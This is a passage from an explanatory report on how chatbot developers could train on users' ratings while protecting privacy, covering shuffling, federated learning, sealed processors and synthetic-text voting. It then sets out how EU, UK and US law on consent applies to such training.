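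The 2020 result still stands, but *A Unified Framework and Efficient Computation for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (Su, Cheng and Wang, 2025) describes a flaw in a later, supposedly stronger proof that several other papers had already built on. In the paper's tests, its own method gave values of ε at least 10% lower than earlier methods did.

A bigger concern is that the mixing could fail. At ε₀ = 8, a company that could link ratings to users would have the true rating 99.97% of the time. In *Encode, Shuffle, Analyze Privacy Revisited* (2020), Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues made an accurate map from smartphone locations with a central ε of 0.5, but the local ε was about 12. They conclude that such accuracy requires great trust in whoever anonymizes the reports.

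ENPA spread that trust across several organizations. Suppose a phone's noisy answer is 1. The phone picks a random number, say 382, and sends 382 to one server and −381 to another. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all phones. Adding the two servers' totals cancels the random numbers and leaves the sum of the noisy answers. (The real arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so neither number alone reveals the answer.) Each phone also sends a proof that its answer is 0 or 1, which stops a cheater from submitting 500.

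A public health authority ran one server and an independent organization ran the other. Building the system took Apple, Google, the nonprofit ISRG, the research organization MITRE and the US National Cancer Institute (Geoghegan, 2022, *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*). A chatbot company that wanted to copy the system would have to find a partner its users trusted.

Mixing would work well for ratings but would help much less with conversations. Almost every long conversation is unique, and Prochlo's intermediary discards anything too few people send, so it would discard almost all of them. If it forwarded the conversations anyway, the developer could read them.

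Bittau and colleagues also protect people by breaking their data into pieces. For example, a device can send someone's movie ratings two at a time, so that nobody sees the whole list. Dana Reyes's phone could split the conversation about ibuprofen in the same way, but if "transplant" and "ibuprofen" ended up in different pieces, a reward model couldn't learn that the answer was dangerous.

### Training on users' devices

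In federated learning, the developer sends the model to users' devices instead of collecting their data. Each device computes how its data would change the model and returns only that change, a list of numbers called an update. The server averages the updates from many devices to make the next version. For ratings, a user's phone would train the reward model on the rated conversation stored there and send back the update.

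Those numbers can still reveal a lot. In a keyboard model, for instance, an update can show which words someone typed, because the parameters for those words change the most. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates by having devices add random masks that cancel out. Suppose two phones need to send 3 and 5. They agree on a random number, 40, that the server doesn't know. The first phone adds it and sends 43, and the second subtracts it and sends −35. The server adds these and gets 8, the correct total, but can't recover either phone's original number. With a thousand phones, each pair can agree on its own mask.

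If a phone loses its connection halfway through, its masks no longer cancel, and the other phones have to help remove them. According to Bittau and colleagues, the method's drawbacks include needing phones to be online and needing several rounds of messages. They also point out that engineers can see only statistics, which was one of the complaints about RAPPOR.

The sum of many phones' updates can still expose one person's update. A dishonest server could fill a batch with 999 fake phones and subtract their updates from the sum, leaving only Dana's. To guard against this, each phone can add noise to its update. If the total needs noise with a standard deviation of σ, each of 1,000 phones adds noise with a standard deviation of σ/√1,000, about 3% of σ. But if the 999 fake phones add none, only that 3% protects Dana. Whoever runs the system therefore has to check that the phones are real,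 or users have to trust the server to add the noise.

Google has used federated learning with differential privacy to train the models that suggest the next word in its Gboard keyboard. The first, for Spanish in 2022, had an ε of 8.9 with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, covering everything a device contributed to training. By 2023 Google had trained more than 20 such models, two of which also used secure aggregation. Google stated the models' guarantees in a related unit, and they convert to ε values of roughly 4 to 15. These values are fairly large, but they cover a person's whole contribution, whereas Apple's telemetry values cover a single report.

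Keyboards are close to an ideal case for training on the phone itself. The model that suggests words has only a few million parameters, the text is already on the phone, and the next word someone types shows whether the suggestion was right. A reward model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, which is more memory than most phones have. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter would reduce that to 4 gigabytes, but training needs extra memory. With LoRA, the phone could train only ten million added parameters, which would reduce each update from 16 gigabytes to about 20 megabytes.

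Federated learning also can't hide a conversation from a company whose servers took part in it. It would protect Dana only if the chatbot ran on the phone, or if the servers deleted each message after answering it and left the only copy on the phone. A small assistant that runs on the phone could offer this protection now. With large chatbots, the protection would mostly depend on the company keeping its promise to delete messages, which users have no way to check.

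### Sealed processors

A sealed processor, or trusted execution environment (TEE), can make a developer's promise not to see conversations checkable. It encrypts the data in its memory so that even the server's owner can't read it. It also produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the exact program it is running. A phone can verify this statement before sending anything.

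Apple has used its own version, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024 to answer requests that are too demanding for a phone. In June 2026 it extended the system to Google's data centers and Nvidia's processors, but planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). Google has a similar service for its Gemini models. The features that use it include Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on Pixel phones, and the summaries in the Recorder app (Yagnik, 2025, *Private AI Compute*).

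These services answer users' requests but don't train on them. Apple requires Private Cloud Compute to keep nothing from a request after answering it, which leaves no stored conversations to train on. According to 9to5Mac, Apple's agreement with Google also forbids Google from training on Apple customers' requests.

Google has gone a step further in a system that learns from sealed data. In Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, it works like this:

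1. The phone encrypts the data and attaches a policy, which lists the programs that may open it and the ε and δ they must use.
2. Before sending anything, the phone checks that the policy appears in a public log. The software that manages the keys must be in the log too.
3. The key software, which runs in a sealed processor itself, releases the key only to the programs on the list.
4. Those programs process the data, add noise, and release only the totals.
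5. The key software records which data has been used, and it erases the keys when they expire.

Outsiders can compare the log with the published source code. If a court ordered Google to read future uploads, Google would have to publish a policy that allowed it, and anyone watching the log could notice. Data already uploaded would stay locked, because it would still be bound by the policy it was uploaded under.

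A policy could also name a program that trains a reward model with DP-SGD. Dana's phone would encrypt the conversation and the rating, the sealed processor would train on both, and only the noisy model would leave it. If sealed processors also generated the chatbot's replies, the company would never hold a readable copy. This seems the most promising design for rated conversations, since it is the only one that lets a large model learn from the full text. But Google's system has so far produced only counts, not trained models.

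Computing power is one obstacle. Cheu and colleagues describe a system that runs a four-billion-parameter language model on ordinary processors, and they were still adding sealed graphics processors for models above 20 billion parameters. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) argues that sealed processors are currently the only practical way to protect text while a language model works on it. It also finds that ordinary processors with built-in support for AI calculations can cost less than sealed Nvidia H100s. But that study is about answering requests, and training takes far more computation.

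The other obstacle is that people keep breaking the hardware's security. SecurityWeek reported on TEE.fail, an attack that extracts keys from Intel and AMD processors by placing a device between the processor and its memory. It can also defeat Nvidia's protections, but it requires physical access to the server. Fabricked, which researchers disclosed in April 2026, needs only software. A malicious cloud company could use it to read and change memory on AMD servers and forge attestations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked*. The Hacker News reported more attacks in August and September, and AMD scheduled some of the firmware updates for November and December.

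An attack that requires control of the server is a more serious concern here than it might seem in ordinary cloud computing, because this design is supposed to keep out the server's operator. Google's analytics system has run on the same type of AMD processor that Fabricked attacks.

Cheu and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who watches the server can learn a little from the length of the encrypted data, how long programs run, and which parts of memory they use. Apple says its version on Google Cloud supplements the sealed hardware with a record of every machine. For the parts that would do the most harm if compromised, it also requires attestations that trace back to at least two independent suppliers. A sealed processor does not give the certainty of a mathematical proof, but it protects much better than a company policy because an employee can't simply open a file.

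### Summaries instead of training data

A developer can also use topic counts to decide what to improve, without training on the conversations. Google uses its sealed system to produce such counts for its Recorder app. A language model inside the processor reads each transcript and assigns it a topic. The system then counts the topics, adds noise, and shows Google only the distribution of topics. The processor wipes the model's working memory after each upload, so one person's text can't affect how the model sorts the next person's.

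The policy fixes the amount of noise but not the question, so Google can change the question without weakening the guarantee. Even a question designed to pick out Dana's upload would reveal almost nothing, because the noise hides any single upload. If Meta had suspected that its assistant was saying goodbye too early, it could have had a sealed model count the replies with hearts that did so. But Cheu and colleagues' example policy allows each upload to be used only once, so a follow-up question would need new data.

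Choosing the amount of noise can leak information too. The more topics one upload can count toward, the more noise the total needs, so Google's system first estimates how many topics a typical upload covers, using the 83rd percentile. Suppose an attacker mixes Alice's upload, which covers one or two topics, with 82 fake ones that cover one topic and 17 that cover two. When the 100 uploads are sorted by number of topics, the 83rd covers as many as Alice's does. The attacker could then learn from the amount of noise whether Alice's upload had a second, embarrassing topic. The system prevents this by adding noise to the percentile as well and by using different uploads for the estimate and the count.

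The guarantee covers one upload at a time, but Cheu and colleagues plan to let developers protect everything a user uploads over a period such as a week.

Chatbot companies have also built systems to summarize conversations they already hold. Anthropic's Clio has Claude summarize each conversation without private details, group similar summaries, and describe the groups. Analysts see only groups with enough different users. This keeps people from reading the chats, but Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, and the original conversations stay on Anthropic's servers. Urania, from researchers at Google, adds noise to the grouping and to the keywords that describe each group, and a language model then writes the summary from the keywords alone. Either system could sort thumbs-down ratings by subject and describe the problems, but a reward model couldn't be trained on those descriptions.

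### Artificial text chosen by vote

The developer can get readable examples without collecting anyone's messages by writing them itself. Making them resemble what people really write is difficult, but private votes can help.

Apple described such a system for email summaries in April 2025. Apple generates a large set of artificial emails, such as an invitation to play tennis. It turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to some of the users who have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few of the user's recent emails and sends back a report, with random noise added, of which artificial email is closest. Apple learns which artificial emails are picked most often overall but not which one any particular device picked. It can then write variations of the most popular ones, for example by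 changing tennis to soccer, and repeat the process.

Votes need far less data than text because the list of possible answers is short. Suppose a developer writes 100 artificial complaints, and 50,000 phones each vote for the closest match at ε = 4. Each phone reports its true choice 36% of the time and otherwise reports one of the other 99 at random. A complaint that is the closest match for no phones still gets about 330 votes. A complaint that is the closest match for 2% of phones gets about 670, a difference of 19 standard deviations.

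A phone's privacy losses add up over rounds, so it is better to ask different phones each round. The developer could also mix the votes, as ENPA did, which would reduce the noise needed to protect privacy.

Researchers have also started to use the votes to train the generator. In POPri, a method from 2025, the server generates several candidates for each prompt, and devices privately score how similar they are to the user's own text. POPri pairs a high-scoring candidate, treated as the preferred reply, with a lower-scoring one, treated as the rejected reply, and trains the generator on these pairs with DPO. The generator gradually learns to write the kind of text people have on their devices. Because it runs on the server, it can be much too large to fit on a phone.

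Apple's published data sources are consistent with this approach. Apple (2026) lists public, licensed and synthetic data, along with data from user studies, as sources for its generative models. Apple also tells users who share analytics that it may collect trends about the content its AI features process.

For ratings, a phone could report both the artificial exchange closest to the real one and whether the user liked the real one. With 100 artificial exchanges and two possible ratings, there would be 200 combinations, and the phone would report the true one 22% of the time at ε = 4. The developer would get a set of readable exchanges with approximate ratings, the kind of data needed to train a reward model.

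But similar conversations can deserve different ratings. The closest match to Dana's conversation might be a question about ibuprofen from someone with healthy kidneys. Dana's thumbs-down would then count against an answer that was good for that person. The developer could write a version that mentions a transplant, but only if it had already thought of the problem. Votes seem to be a good way to learn what people ask about and how they phrase it, but a poor way to learn which answers were wrong.

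The table compares the designs on the three kinds of exposure, assuming that the developer adds enough noise to whatever it releases or trains and, except with Clio, keeps no other copy of the conversation.

| Design | What the developer's staff can see | What a thief or court can get from the company | What someone can learn from the trained model | Main uses so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reports | Noisy ratings without names, and any text sent with them | The same | Little about any one rating | Software statistics, exposure alerts |
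| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Sums of updates | Sums of updates | Little about any one user | Keyboard suggestions |
| Sealed processors | Only what the approved program releases, unless the hardware fails | Encrypted text, unless the hardware fails | Little about any one conversation | Answering requests, counting topics |
| Artificial text with votes | Artificial text and noisy votes | The same | Little about any one vote | Email summaries |
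| Summaries in sealed processors | Noisy totals, unless the hardware fails | Encrypted text and noisy totals | No model is trained | Recorder topics |
| Clio | Descriptions of groups | The original conversations | No model is trained | Studying how people use Claude |

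## When do EU and UK law require consent?

Under EU and UK law, a company can often train on ratings without consent by relying on its legitimate interests. It usually needs consent to use sensitive details, such as a medical history, or to take information from a user's device that it doesn't need for the service. The hardest case is a thumbs-down from someone who has opted out of training, because neither consent nor legitimate interests is a good legal basis for using it.

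### Consent and legitimate interests

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about anyone who can be identified, which includes most stored conversations. A company needs a legal basis for each purpose it uses them for. For training, the realistic choices are consent and legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, noted in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that neither ranks above the other.

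Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Users must be able to refuse without losing the service, and they must know who will use the conversation and what for. They have to agree through a statement or a clear action, so silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. The company must be able to prove that they agreed, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

Legitimate interests let a company use personal data without asking, if it passes a three-step test:

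1. The company has an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real. One of the EDPB's examples is developing a chatbot to assist users.
2. The company needs the data for that interest and has no less intrusive way to pursue it. Regulators pay particular attention to the amount of data.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest. This depends partly on what they could reasonably expect, given what the company told them and the privacy settings it offered.

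Chatbot companies can easily pass the first step, but the balancing is harder. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, a 2023 case about Meta's data collection, the EU Court of Justice accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest. However, it doubted that this interest could outweigh the rights of Facebook's users, given how much data Meta collected about them.

### A thumbs-down after opting out

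Suppose Dana Reyes turned training off, then asked about ibuprofen and gave the answer a thumbs-down because it ignored the kidney transplant. The company keeps the whole conversation and wants to train on it, as OpenAI's help page allows.

Dana arguably consented. Clicking is deliberate and optional, and the chatbot works just as well for people who never rate anything. The GDPR doesn't require a signature or a tick-box, and its recitals allow consent through conduct that clearly shows agreement in context. People who send feedback presumably want the company to act on it, which is hard to do without seeing the reply. If the button opened a box explaining that the company would keep the conversation and train on it, and Dana then pressed "Send", that would probably be valid consent for ordinary data.

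Without such a box, the argument is weak. A thumbs-down means the answer was bad. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice considered an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box for cookies. It held that consent must relate specifically to the use of data in question, so pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to cookies. Pressing a button to criticize an answer seems no closer to consenting to training. Dana had also, in effect, already been asked about training and had refused. A sentence on a help page that Dana may never have opened can hardly make the click count as consent.

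The click would also cover too much. It would release messages Dana wrote long before there was anything to rate, and it would let the company use them to investigate the bad answer and to train future models. Under the GDPR's recitals, consent is presumed not to be freely given if people can't consent to each use separately where appropriate. Users can often undo a rating with another click, but that withdraws consent only if the company then stops using the conversation.

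The company could rely on legitimate interests, but it would have to do so from the start, because the EDPB's guidelines on consent don't allow a switch after users' consent turns out to be invalid. It would then have to explain why it needs the whole conversation and not just the last few turns, and why it needs conversations from people who opted out when many others haven't. It might answer that ratings are scarce and that people who opt out ask about different things. That is plausible, but the opt-out weighs heavily against the company in the balancing test, since someone who has turned training off would reasonably expect to be left out.

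A regulator might well accept that the company can keep the rated reply for a while to investigate the complaint. Training on the whole conversation seems much harder to justify on either basis. If Dana had left the training setting on after a clear notice, the company would have a much better case for training, at least on the parts of the conversation that don't concern Dana's health.

### Health, other people and children

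Legitimate interests alone can't justify using Dana's mention of the transplant. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and several other subjects unless an exception applies. The exception that best fits a chatbot is explicit consent. It requires an express statement, such as "I agree that you may train on the health details in this conversation," so a thumbs-down isn't enough.

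The Court of Justice interprets the ban broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that a customer's online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even if the medicines need no prescription. In the 2023 Meta case, it held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set. A strict reading of that ruling could stop a company from training on a large batch of rated chats because a few of them mention an illness.

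Nobody can consent on behalf of another adult whose name comes up in a chat. If Dana had mentioned that a colleague was in rehab, even Dana's explicit consent would not cover the colleague. The company might rely on legitimate interests to use the colleague's name and job, but none of the exceptions in Article 9 seems to cover the information about rehab. Under the GDPR, the company also has to tell the colleague that it holds the data, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, as it probably would for most people named in chats.

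Children can consent for themselves to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, though countries can lower this to 13. France chose 15 and Germany kept 16, so a 15-year-old in Berlin couldn't validly consent to training without a parent's agreement. These age limits don't apply when the company relies on legitimate interests, but a child's interests weigh more heavily than an adult's in the balancing test. In both cases, the company needs some idea of which users are children.

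### Withdrawal after training

If Dana gave valid consent and withdrew it a month later, the training the company had already done would remain lawful. The company would have to stop using the conversation, and delete it unless it had another legal basis for keeping it.

A company that has removed the link between a conversation and the user's account can refuse many requests to delete the conversation, but not if the person supplies enough information to find it. For example, Dana could send the company the sentence about teaching Latin and coaching fencing, and the company could search for it.

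The company may also have to change the trained model if it still contains personal data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance is insignificant that anyone could extract personal data about the people it was trained on, or obtain such data through queries, deliberately or not. Regulators have to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The GDPR doesn't apply to running a model that passes this test, so Dana would have no right to have it retrained. If the model fails the test, a deletion request could in principle apply to the model too.

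A reward model that outputs only scores should pass the anonymity test more easily than a chatbot trained to imitate highly rated replies. Adding noise during training would also help. The EDPB mentions differential privacy among the measures regulators can consider, but it does not specify a value for ε. A mathematical guarantee of ε = 1 for everything a user contributed would be strong evidence on its own. With ε = 8 for each conversation, the company would probably also need to show that real attacks fail.

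Whether the model is anonymous also matters if the company never had a legal basis for the training. If it is anonymous, the EDPB thinks the unlawful training should not affect the model's later use, although the regulator can still penalize the training itself. If the model contains personal data, regulators decide case by case and can even order the company to delete the model. Another business that uses such a model must also check appropriately whether the developer trained it lawfully.

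### Taking data from the user's device

Article 5(3) of a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's phone or computer or reads information already there. This is often called the cookie rule. The only exceptions are transmitting a communication and access that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Improving a product is not an exception, and a company can't rely on legitimate interests instead of consent.

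The rule covers all information on the device, whether or not it is personal, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Planet49*. Adding noise to the information therefore doesn't remove the need for consent. To make a RAPPOR report about a user's homepage, Chrome read the address from the computer and sent Google data derived from it. Under the EDPB's guidelines on Article 5(3), finalized in 2024, this counts as access to the device even if the software processes the information locally and sends only the result. By that reasoning, a company also needs consent for federated learning and for votes on artificial emails. Google did ask users to agree before collecting RAPPOR reports, and Apple did so before collecting its email votes.

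A thumbs-down in an ordinary chatbot is different because the user chooses to send it. The company can argue that transmitting the rating is necessary for a feature the user requested. The conversation is already on the company's servers, so keeping it there doesn't involve reading anything from the user's device.

Under the cookie rule, a company may need each user's consent to measure on their phones how often people rephrase their questions, even if it collects only a noisy count. The rule wouldn't apply if the company instead stored the full text of the same conversations on its servers, though the GDPR would. The cookie rule therefore gives companies some reason to choose the less private design.

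### Whether a randomized rating is still personal data

Randomly flipping ratings on a user's phone doesn't automatically take them outside the GDPR. The most important recent ruling on this is *EDPS v SRB*, from September 4, 2025. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, describes how the case arose. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It invited their comments, replaced the names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte might receive their comments.

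Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the court in that case held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. A thumbs-down is also a personal opinion, and flipping it at random doesn't obviously stop it from relating to the user, since the GDPR also covers false information about people and gives them a right to correct it.

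Data with the names replaced by codes is not always personal data, according to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025). It depends on whether someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The same comments could therefore be personal data for the SRB, which held the key to the codes, but perhaps not for Deloitte. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls this a relative approach. But the SRB still had to tell people who would receive their comments, because that duty depends on whether the organization collecting the data can identify them at the time.

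The result for a noisy thumbs-down depends on how it travels:

- If it arrives with an account ID, it is personal data, however small ε is.
- If it arrives with an IP address that the company then deletes, as in Apple's system, it is probably personal data when it arrives. It may stop being personal once the company can no longer link it to anyone.
- If an independent intermediary removes the identifiers first, the company may never hold personal data. The intermediary still might.

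European guidance on anonymization from 2014 sets out three tests: whether someone could single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. One thumbs-down without an identifier can't single anyone out and is hard to link to other ratings. What someone could infer from it depends on how much noise is added. If an observer knew which user sent it, the reported thumbs-down would be weak evidence of that user's real rating at ε = 1 but nearly conclusive at ε = 8. The guidance covers differential privacy but sets no limit for ε, so a company that picks a large value has to rely on keeping the reports unlinked.

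Randomizing a rating does not keep it anonymous if it is sent with the conversation, which may identify the user by itself. Even when the company receives only anonymous ratings, its software starts with the user's true rating on the phone and randomizes it there. European regulators regard anonymizing personal data as a use of that data, so the company may still need a legal basis for this step. Legitimate interests should usually be enough for ordinary ratings, since it is hard to think of a less intrusive way to count them.

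### Regulators and courts

Italy's data protection authority acted first, ordering OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it at the end of April after adding, among other things, a way for Europeans to object to training. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had failed to be transparent, and had no proper age checks. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026, so the fine is a poor guide to what the law requires.

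Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court in August 2024 to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between May 7 and August 1, and the case ended in September when X made that commitment permanent. The court therefore did not decide whether legitimate interests covered the training. On the day the case ended, the commission asked the EDPB for the guidance that became Opinion 28/2024. In April 2025, the commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training.

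Meta did better in Germany, where the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request on May 23, 2025 to stop it from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective, less intrusive alternative. It also considered that Meta had told users about the plan and let them object. It interpreted the ban in Article 9 narrowly, applying it to sensitive details about other people only after the person affected asked for their removal. The group could not appeal the decision, which came in an urgent proceeding, but a full trial remained possible. In August, a court in Schleswig rejected a similar request because it was not urgent.

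The Cologne ruling is the most favorable of these to AI companies, but it offers limited support for training on rated chats because it concerned posts that were already public, and chatbot conversations are usually private. Users' ability to object also helped Meta's case, so a company that overrides a user's objection when they click thumbs-down would lose one of its best arguments.

### The Digital Omnibus

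The EU may soon make it easier to train without consent. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, among other laws. The proposal would recognize developing and operating AI as a legitimate interest under the GDPR, according to the law firm Arendt's summary, *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*.

In the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, a May 2026 draft deleted the AI clause, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The position the governments agreed on October 21 contains a version of the clause, in a new Article 88bis. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives details of the Council's text, and the table compares its main points with current law.

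| Subject | Current law | Council's position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI on personal data | Possible on the basis of legitimate interests, but disputed | Names legitimate interests as a possible basis |
| Sensitive data in training sets | Banned unless an exception applies | Allowed if incidental; the company must delete what it finds or, if it can't, keep it out of the model's output |
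| Data with names replaced by codes | Depends on who can identify the person, under *EDPS v SRB* | Not personal for a third party that can't identify the person; a company processing data on another's behalf stays under the GDPR |
| Reading data from devices | Two exceptions to consent | Six exceptions, including anonymous, aggregated audience measurement |
| Asking again after a refusal | No fixed wait | At least four months for the same purpose |

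People disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls it a "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would generally prevail over users' rights, and that the safeguards the Council mentions, such as the right to object, already apply. Cornelißen thinks companies' interests would still have to be balanced against users' rights, because the clause still refers to the ordinary rule on legitimate interests. On that reading, Dana's opt-out would still count, and the clause would mostly help companies with the first step of the test, which they usually pass anyway. On noyb's reading, the clause could make the rest of the test close to a formality. The wording allows both readings, so courts would probably have to decide.

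The right to object matters more for Dana. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to AI training, which would have made opt-outs very hard to override. The Council instead refers to the existing right, which requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation and lets a company refuse if it has compelling grounds.

The exception for sensitive data might not cover Dana's transplant either. A company that stores rated conversations knows that many users ask medical questions, even if it does not set out to collect medical histories. It could call the medical details incidental, but a regulator could reply that they are a predictable part of what it chose to keep.

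The Commission had wanted to deal with pseudonymized data by narrowing the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EDPB and the EDPS opposed this and that the governments kept the existing definition. The Council's separate article on pseudonymized data could help a chatbot company that receives noisy ratings from an independent intermediary, but an intermediary working on the company's behalf would remain under the GDPR.

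The new exception for audience measurement would help with simple telemetry, but the provider couldn't share the data, combine it with data from elsewhere or use it for anything else. A noisy count of how many people use a chatbot feature might qualify. Using the same reports to train a reward model would be another purpose, so it would still need consent unless a different exception applied. Member states would have 24 months to put the device rule into national law.

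None of these changes is in force. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own, which it expects to do in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), and its political groups were still far apart in October (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). On November 19 a coalition of campaigners urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). The AI clause was dropped from one draft and restored in another, so a company would be unwise to rely on it when designing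 its rating button.

### Where UK law differs

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, with the same definition of consent and the same three-step test for legitimate interests, so Dana's thumbs-down would raise the same problems in the UK as in the EU. UK courts can take *EDPS v SRB* into account but don't have to follow it. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), already takes a similar view, that the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. In its guidance on privacy technology, the ICO accepts that local DP can produce anonymous data if the noise is sufficient, again without setting an ε.

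Children in the UK can consent to an online service's use of their data from age 13, so a 15-year-old could agree to training there but not in Germany.

UK and EU law differ mainly in the device rule. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added an exception, in force since February 2026, for collecting statistics about how people use a service in order to improve it. The company has to explain what it is doing, offer a simple and free way to object, and share the information only with those helping to make the improvements. A UK chatbot app could therefore probably collect noisy counts of thumbs-down ratings or rephrased questions unless the user opts out. In most of the EU, an app that measured rephrasing on the phone would still have to ask first. The UK exception probably wouldn't cover federated learning, because training a model on individual conversations goes well beyond collecting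 statistics.

The Act also lists several purposes, such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies, for which companies no longer have to balance their interests against people's rights. Training AI is not on the list. When Meta resumed plans to train on British users' public posts in September 2024, it relied on ordinary legitimate interests and simplified its objection form. The ICO did not approve the plan and said Meta had to show that it complied with the law.

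## What consent do other countries require?

Outside Europe, the rules on training with users' chats range from US federal law, which has no general consent requirement, to the laws of China and India, where consent is the normal starting point. Most countries have stricter rules for health details and children's data. None of the countries covered here has a rule written for ratings, so if a user opts out of training and then clicks thumbs-down, the effect of that click depends on how regulators would apply more general rules.

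### Company promises in US federal law

The main US federal limit on training with adults' conversations is a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A company can largely choose its own terms, but it has to keep to them.

In February 2024, the FTC warned in a post that companies seeking AI training data might use their own users' data despite having promised to protect it. The agency was concerned about companies that start training on users' data and announce it only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms, according to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024).

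According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024), a company needs affirmative consent to apply a material change in its terms to data it has already collected. Suppose Dana Reyes asks a chatbot about ibuprofen in March, when the company promises not to train on chats, and in June the company changes its terms to allow training. On this reading, the company would need Dana's consent to train on the March chat, though a clear notice might be enough for chats after the change.

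The post is guidance from the previous administration and doesn't bind anyone, but the FTC had acted on the same idea two decades earlier. It charged Gateway Learning, which sold the reading program Hooked on Phonics, with changing its privacy policy to share customers' data without telling them or getting their consent.

If a company trained on a thumbs-down from a user who had opted out, the FTC would ask whether it had misled reasonable users about something that mattered to them. Many users would probably trust a switch that turns training off, even if a separate help page made an exception for ratings. The company would be safer if it explained the exception next to the rating button. IAPP's *Consumer protection in the age of AI* points out that companies also can't rely on consent they got through a deceptive design.

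### Orders to delete models

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, but it can make the company delete models and algorithms. In January 2024, the FTC noted that it had ordered businesses to delete those developed even partly from unlawfully obtained data. It added that a company that promises not to train on customers' data may break the law if it then does so, directly or through a workaround.

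One such order, in 2021, concerned the photo storage app Everalbum. The company had trained face recognition on users' photos and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite saying it would delete them. It had to delete the photos and the models it had made with them. In a later case, the drugstore chain Rite Aid had to delete images and algorithms from its face recognition system.

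A similar order could be very expensive for a chatbot company. If the company had unlawfully trained a reward model on rated chats and then used it to train a chatbot, the FTC could argue that both models came partly from those chats. Adding noise during training probably wouldn't help, because the order would depend on how the company got the data rather than whether anyone could extract it. In Europe, by contrast, a company may be able to keep an anonymous model even if the training was unlawful.

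### Children's chats in the US

Federal law does require a parent's verifiable consent before a service collects personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or knows the user is a child. The FTC (2025) amended this rule and tightened its requirements on security, deletion and storage. The amendments took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

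When the FTC announced the amended rule, it explained that parents must agree separately before a service discloses a child's data to third parties. Disclosures integral to the service are exempt, but American Legal Blogger quotes FTC commentary that disclosing data to train AI is not integral.

The separate consent covers disclosure, so whether a company needs it depends on who trains the model. If a homework chatbot passes a ten-year-old's rated chats to an outside AI developer, the parent has to approve that in addition to the child's use of the chatbot. If the homework company trains its own model, the parent's ordinary consent can be enough, provided the company has explained this use of the chats. The company also has to publish its business reason for keeping children's data and when it will delete the data.

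Teenagers from 13 to 17 fall outside the rule, although many of them use general chatbots.

### California's opt-outs

California's privacy law lets people stop a business from selling their personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising. A sale doesn't have to involve money, so Dana could opt out if a chatbot company gave her rated chats to another developer in return for computing power. But this right doesn't cover a company's use of chats to train its own chatbot. The state's privacy agency drafted a right to opt out of some kinds of training, then dropped it from the rules it completed in 2025.

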